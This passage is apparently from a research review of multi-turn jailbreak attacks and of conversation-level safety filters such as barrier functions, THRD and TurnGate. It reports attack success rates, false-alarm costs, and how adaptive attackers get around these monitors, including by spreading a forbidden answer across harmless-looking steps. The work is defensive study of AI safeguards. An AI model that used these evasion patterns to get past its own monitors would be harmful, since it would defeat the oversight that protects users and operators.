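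The choice of which replies to score therefore changes how much feedback appears to help. On HarmBench requests to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the reply-reading attacker led by 23.3 points when only the last reply counted, but by 6.9 points when any reply did. Most of the 23.3-point lead came from not ending on a failure after an earlier success. Feng and colleagues defend scoring only the last reply because counting any reply gives longer attacks more chances. For safety, though, it makes sense to report both, since the user has already read any harmful text that came before a refusal.

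Another comparison gave both attackers the same number of turns and counted a success in any reply. Within three turns, the reply-reading attacker led by an average of 2.9 points on AdvBench and 10.9 on HarmBench across five targets. Within ten turns, it trailed by 1.6 points on AdvBench and led by 5.0 on HarmBench. Of these comparisons, this one comes closest to testing the value of reading replies under an equal turn limit, and the advantage was modest. The three-turn limit also disadvantaged the scripted attacker, whose plan was meant to last seven turns. The attackers still differed in their training, so even these smaller gaps may not measure the value of the replies.

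### An experiment that would isolate feedback

A decisive experiment would use the same message writer throughout and change only the replies it receives. It would need four versions:

1. The writer reads each reply to its own messages and continues the chat.
2. The writer receives no replies and produces the whole script from the request alone.
3. The writer receives replies from a different run of the same request, while the target receives the writer's messages as usual.
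4. The writer reads each reply, but sends every new message in a fresh chat.

Each version would make the same number of calls to the target, say ten, and none would stop early. The experimenters would keep every reply, score it afterwards with a judge that the writer had never used, and check a sample by hand. For any number of calls up to the limit, they could then report how often the attack succeeded in the last reply and how often it succeeded in at least one reply.

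The difference between versions 1 and 2 would measure how much this writer gains from reading the target's replies. Version 3 is needed because seeing any replies might help the writer by showing how the target usually answers. If version 3 did as well as version 1, the writer would be benefiting from general knowledge of the target rather than from what happened in its own conversation. Comparing versions 1 and 4 would show whether keeping the earlier exchange in the target's context helps, since the writer learns from the replies in both.

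The experimenters should also resend the messages from successful version 1 conversations as scripts, several times each, to a target that samples its replies. If the scripts worked as often as new adaptive conversations, the writer would have needed feedback only to find the messages. If they worked much less often, the writer would have to keep reading the target's replies to succeed reliably.

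Each version should also have the same number of practice calls in its own format, because a writer trained to answer replies might produce poor scripts only because it had never written one. The experimenters should then test all four versions on the model used for practice and on an unfamiliar one. If the theory is right, the advantage of version 1 over version 2 should be larger on the unfamiliar model.

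The experiment would have to be larger than most so far. With one independent attempt at each of 159 requests and success rates near 50%, a test at the usual 5% significance level would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 16 percentage points between two versions. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 390 requests per version, although giving every version the same requests could reduce that number.

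This design doesn't require harmful requests. Meeting an exact word count, as in the revision experiments, would be a good first task because a program can score every reply without error.

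## Safeguards that judge the whole conversation

The company that runs a target model can also follow the conversation and decide at each turn whether to allow, change or block a message or reply. Many filters instead judge each message separately.

Suppose a school's tutoring assistant may explain any single step of a homework problem but must not give a complete solution. A student asks about the five steps one at a time. Each question is allowed, but the five replies together make up the complete solution. A filter that judges single messages computes a verdict b(uₜ), so it must treat the fifth question the same way whether or not the student already has the first four answers. If it blocks that question, it also blocks students who only need help with step five. A filter that computes b(cₜ, uₜ) can consider what the assistant has already revealed. If it also receives the draft reply,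 it can distinguish a hint about the fifth step from an answer that completes the solution.

Access to the history isn't enough, though. In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave Llama Guard 3 entire dialogues, including the reply the model was about to send. It let through 99.8% of the harmless dialogues and 99.8% of the harmful ones. *SpecGuard* (2026) notes that such filters don't account for how the turns relate to each other in time, even when they receive the full history. Averaging a risk score over the turns doesn't solve this, according to an analysis cited in *Cognitive Firewall* (2026). For example, scores of 1, 1 and 5 have the same average as 5, 1 and 1, but only the first series escalates.

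### Acting before the boundary

Soatto and colleagues proposed that chatbots treat toxic output as a region to avoid, much as a robot changes course before it hits an obstacle. They warned that a filter that blocks text only once it looks toxic may act "too little too late", because the line between toxic and acceptable text isn't sharp.

Their alternative gives the system an input v(k) of its own, alongside the user's input u(k):

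x(k+1) = F(x(k), u(k), v(k)) + n(k)

Here x is the state of the conversation and n is the randomness of sampling. The system could simulate how the conversation might continue, estimate the chance that it ends in the toxic region, and intervene well before it gets there. Reminders and activation capping are simple interventions. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) describes a more flexible one, a monitor called TrajSafe that can take no action, ask about the user's intent, redirect the conversation or refuse.

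Interventions also affect ordinary users. Soatto and colleagues therefore want to maximise the number of turns an adversary needs while changing harmless conversations as little as possible. Their formula doesn't quite achieve this, because it gives zero weight to changes in a completely harmless conversation. They don't expect anyone to be able to solve the full optimisation problem for today's models.

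### The neural barrier function

In control theory, engineers use a barrier function to measure whether a system is inside a safe set and to keep it there. In *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025; journal version 2026), Hu, Robey and Liu trained neural networks to do this for conversations.

The first step is to learn a state for the dialogue. An existing embedding model turns each message and reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two small networks, f and g, then learn

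sₖ = f(sₖ₋₁, uₖ)

zₖ = g(sₖ, uₖ)

where uₖ represents the user's message at turn k, zₖ the reply, and sₖ the conversation so far. Training makes g predict the actual replies as closely as possible. But the equation for sₖ contains only the user's messages, so the state is the same whether the target model refused or answered in full. The filter takes account of the target's side of the conversation only through what the networks learned from GPT-3.5-turbo's replies during training.

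Next, a safety predictor h estimates how dangerous the reply to a new message would be. GPT-4o had scored the replies in the training data from 1 to 5, with 5 counting as unsafe. The predictor computes

h(sₖ₋₁, uₖ) = P(unsafe score) − P(most likely safe score)

If the unsafe score has a probability of 30% and the most likely safe score has a probability of 25%, h is 0.05. Because h is positive, the result counts as unsafe, even though the four safe scores together have a probability of 70%.

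The barrier function considers every message that could reasonably come next, a set called Uₖ₋₁, and takes the worst case:

φₖ(s) = max over u in Uₖ₋₁ of h(s, u) + η

The safe set contains the states for which φₖ(s) is below zero. In such a state, no reasonable next message would get an unsafe reply, with a margin of η to spare. To keep the conversation in the safe set, two conditions must hold at every turn:

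φₖ(sₖ₋₁) < 0

max over u in Uₖ₋₁ of φₖ₊₁(f(sₖ₋₁, u)) < 0

The second condition resembles obstacle avoidance in that it rules out any state from which a reasonable message could lead to danger one turn later.

Nobody can list every reasonable message, so the working filter uses a simpler rule. It blocks the user's message, before the target model receives it, if

h(sₖ₋₁, uₖ) + η ≥ 0

This rule checks only the message the user has sent. The filter accounts for later turns only indirectly, because its training penalised high values of h at the next turn, except near the end of each training conversation.

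#### What the theorem guarantees

Hu and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold at every turn, the target model never gives an unsafe reply. In the learned model, the filter enforces the conditions by removing every message that would violate them.

The guarantee holds for the real model only if the predictor h never errs on any reasonable message, because the proof treats a reply as safe whenever h predicts a safe score. The proof also assumes that the same user messages always lead to the same state, although the target models in the experiments sampled their replies at random. It further assumes that users send only messages from the reasonable set, but a real user may send something outside it. To make training practical, Hu and colleagues also assume that each message in their recorded attacks was the most dangerous one possible at that point.

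#### Success rates and lost answers

If the guarantee applied to real models, every attack would fail. Hu and colleagues tested the filter with 200 HarmBench requests and attacks of up to eight turns. ActorAttack is an earlier name for ActorBreaker, and Opposite-day is a tactic from the study of human testers. The last column gives the share of harmless prompts refused in XSTest, a collection of prompts that are safe but touch on sensitive subjects. Each cell shows the rate without and with the filter:

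| Target model | ActorAttack | Crescendo | Opposite-day | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.0% → 3.5% | 56.5% → 26.0% | 72.5% → 32.5% | 0.4% → 2.6% |
| o1 | 51.0% → 9.0% | 44.5% → 28.0% | 53.0% → 21.0% | 3.9% → 5.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% → 4.0% | 21.5% → 12.0% | 9.5% → 4.5% | 5.2% → 7.4% |
| GPT-5 | 35.5% → 4.0% | 35.0% → 15.0% | 32.5% → 10.5% | 5.2% → 12.2% |
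| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.0% → 11.0% | 37.0% → 30.0% | 25.0% → 13.5% | 3.5% → 7.4% |

The filter was trained on conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, so it is impressive that it helped on all five of these models. However, GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the results, which may make the filter look more effective than it is.

The filter reduced helpfulness much more on ordinary exam questions than on XSTest. GPT-4o's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 87.0% to 62.7%. Hu and colleagues counted blocked questions as wrong, so the filter must have blocked about 28% of the questions GPT-4o would have answered correctly. On MT-Bench, which tests multi-turn conversation, the score fell only from 9.35 to 8.77 out of 10.

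These GPT-4o results used a margin of η = 0.001. With no margin, the MMLU score was 85.1%, but Crescendo succeeded 48.5% of the time, not far below its 56.5% without the filter. Hu and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.0005 as a compromise.

The filter did less well in an outside test. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks against Llama-3.1-8B, and the filter lowered the average success rate from 74.9% to 50.6%. ActorAttack's rate fell from 45.0% to 7.5%, but X-Teaming's fell only from 90.8% to 85.8%. Whether an attack was in the filter's original training data doesn't fully explain the difference. Crescendo was in that data and still succeeded 60.0% of the time, while ICON was not, and its rate fell from 86.7% to 7.5%.

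Miah and colleagues got better results by training the target model itself to reason about the conversation before each reply. Their model checks for signs of manipulation and compares an innocent explanation of the user's behaviour with a hostile one. The attacks succeeded 14.5% of the time on average, and the model still fully answered 93.3% of harmless but sensitive prompts, about the same as before. Its training data came from five of the seven attacks, but it also resisted the other two fairly well; they succeeded 19.2% and 20.0% of the time.

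### THRD: adding the past to the present

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, describe a defence that needs no training. A language model scores the risk of the current message, Rᵢ, from 1 to 5. It also judges whether the conversation shows malicious intent and whether the last reply may have helped the user towards harm. THRD combines these judgments in one score:

Fᵢ = Rᵢ + (1 − (Rᵢ − 1)/4) × √(αH² + βA²)

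H and A are the previous turn's alarms from the history and the reply, and each is zero if there was no alarm. The constants α and β set their weights. These alarms count fully when the current message looks harmless and not at all when it already has the maximum risk score.

If the score hasn't fallen over three turns, THRD adds a penalty. It then answers normally, answers with safety constraints or refuses, depending on the total. After one refusal, it refuses everything else in that conversation.

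Ma and colleagues tested THRD on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B against X-Teaming and Tempest, an attack that explores many branches of a conversation. THRD cut the attacks' success rates from 73–100% to 0.2–4.0%. PROACT, a defence that they applied to each turn separately, did nearly as well against Tempest, but X-Teaming still succeeded 24–67% of the time. This suggests that the conversation history matters for some attacks, although the two defences also differ in other ways. More than 70% of attacks were detectable only from the second turn onwards.

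THRD refused 12.4% of the XSTest prompts on Qwen and 18.8% on Llama, compared with 9.6% and 16.0% without it. These increases are small, but XSTest consists of single prompts, so they don't show how often THRD interrupts a long, harmless conversation. Interruptions could be much more common there, because one false alarm at any turn ends the conversation. If a defence had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm at each turn, it would cut off about a third of harmless 20-turn conversations.

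### TurnGate: checking the reply before delivery

THRD evaluates a reply only after the user has received it. Shen and colleagues' monitor, TurnGate, reads the conversation history and the candidate reply before delivery, then passes or blocks the reply. It looks for the first turn that would give the user enough information to cause harm. In the tutoring example, this is the turn that supplies the last missing step. The same questions could have been safe if the assistant had given only hints.

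Shen and colleagues trained TurnGate, which has 4 billion parameters, on attacks about chemistry and cybersecurity and on harmless conversations with similar vocabulary. In tests on new conversations, the results were:

- It let 83.4% of harmless conversations finish, so its false-alarm rate was 16.6%.
- It blocked 41.4% of harmful conversations at exactly the right turn and 40.9% too early.
- It missed the remaining 17.7%.

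Shen and colleagues penalise blocking a real attack early, even though it isn't a safety failure, because at that stage the same conversation could come from an innocent user.

The harmless conversations were deliberately difficult, so TurnGate should raise fewer false alarms in everyday use. But when attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most of the conversations it interrupts are harmless. If one conversation in a thousand were an attack and TurnGate wrongly stopped 1% of the others, it would interrupt about 12 harmless conversations for each attack it caught.

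TurnGate's advantage may come more from its training than from reading replies. GPT-5.2 missed 78.7% of attacks when prompted to judge the whole dialogue, including the candidate reply. With a different prompt and only the user's messages, it missed 41.2%, but it also stopped 35.2% of harmless conversations. The main comparison doesn't include a trained monitor without access to the replies. The training was also fairly specific to its subject. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50.3% of cybersecurity attacks, while one trained on cybersecurity missed 20.8%.

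A monitor that judges whole conversations may not need to be trained on rewards from every later turn. TurnGate's original training gave each decision credit for the rewards at every later turn. Wei and colleagues, who introduced the effective horizon, retrained it with rewards from the current turn alone, from up to six later turns, or from the rest of the conversation. At TurnGate's original decision threshold, counting rewards from more turns generally worked better. When they chose a threshold for each version using separate data, the differences almost disappeared, with a standard deviation of 0.16% in the overall score.

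This doesn't mean that a monitor can ignore the history, since all the versions still read the full dialogue. Distant rewards probably add little because the correct decision at each turn already reflects everything the user has learned so far.

### Testing against attackers who adapt

An attacker can adapt to a defence by responding to its refusals, or by studying the defence and preparing an attack for it, which is a harder test.

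In a demanding test, Shen and colleagues had an attacker hold live conversations with a model defended by TurnGate and change its approach after a block. The attacker succeeded on 26% of requests in one round of five attempts, and on just under 68% in five rounds. By the retry formula, five independent rounds would have raised 26% to 78%, so the attacker could have done this well without learning anything about TurnGate. TurnGate's training data came from the same attack method, which probably helped the defence. Against a different method, TurnGate still lowered the success rate, but by less.

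Hu and colleagues ran a small test in which the attacker could use the barrier function's scores. At each turn of Crescendo, the attacker sampled three messages and sent the one scored as most dangerous. The success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo with the filter rose from 43.0% to 43.5%, or by one request in 200. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the attacker was choosing dangerous messages rather than trying to avoid detection.

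*BarrierSteer* (2026) reports a tougher test of a related method, which steers the model with a learned barrier instead of filtering messages. The test used an adaptive attack that explicitly optimises against defended models. Stronger steering reduced the success of fixed HarmBench attacks to zero, but it didn't always improve resistance to the adaptive attack.

X-Teaming and Tempest both respond to a target's replies, but they predate THRD. Miah and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew how their defence worked might be able to exploit it. The low attack success rates against both defences therefore come from attackers who hadn't prepared for them.
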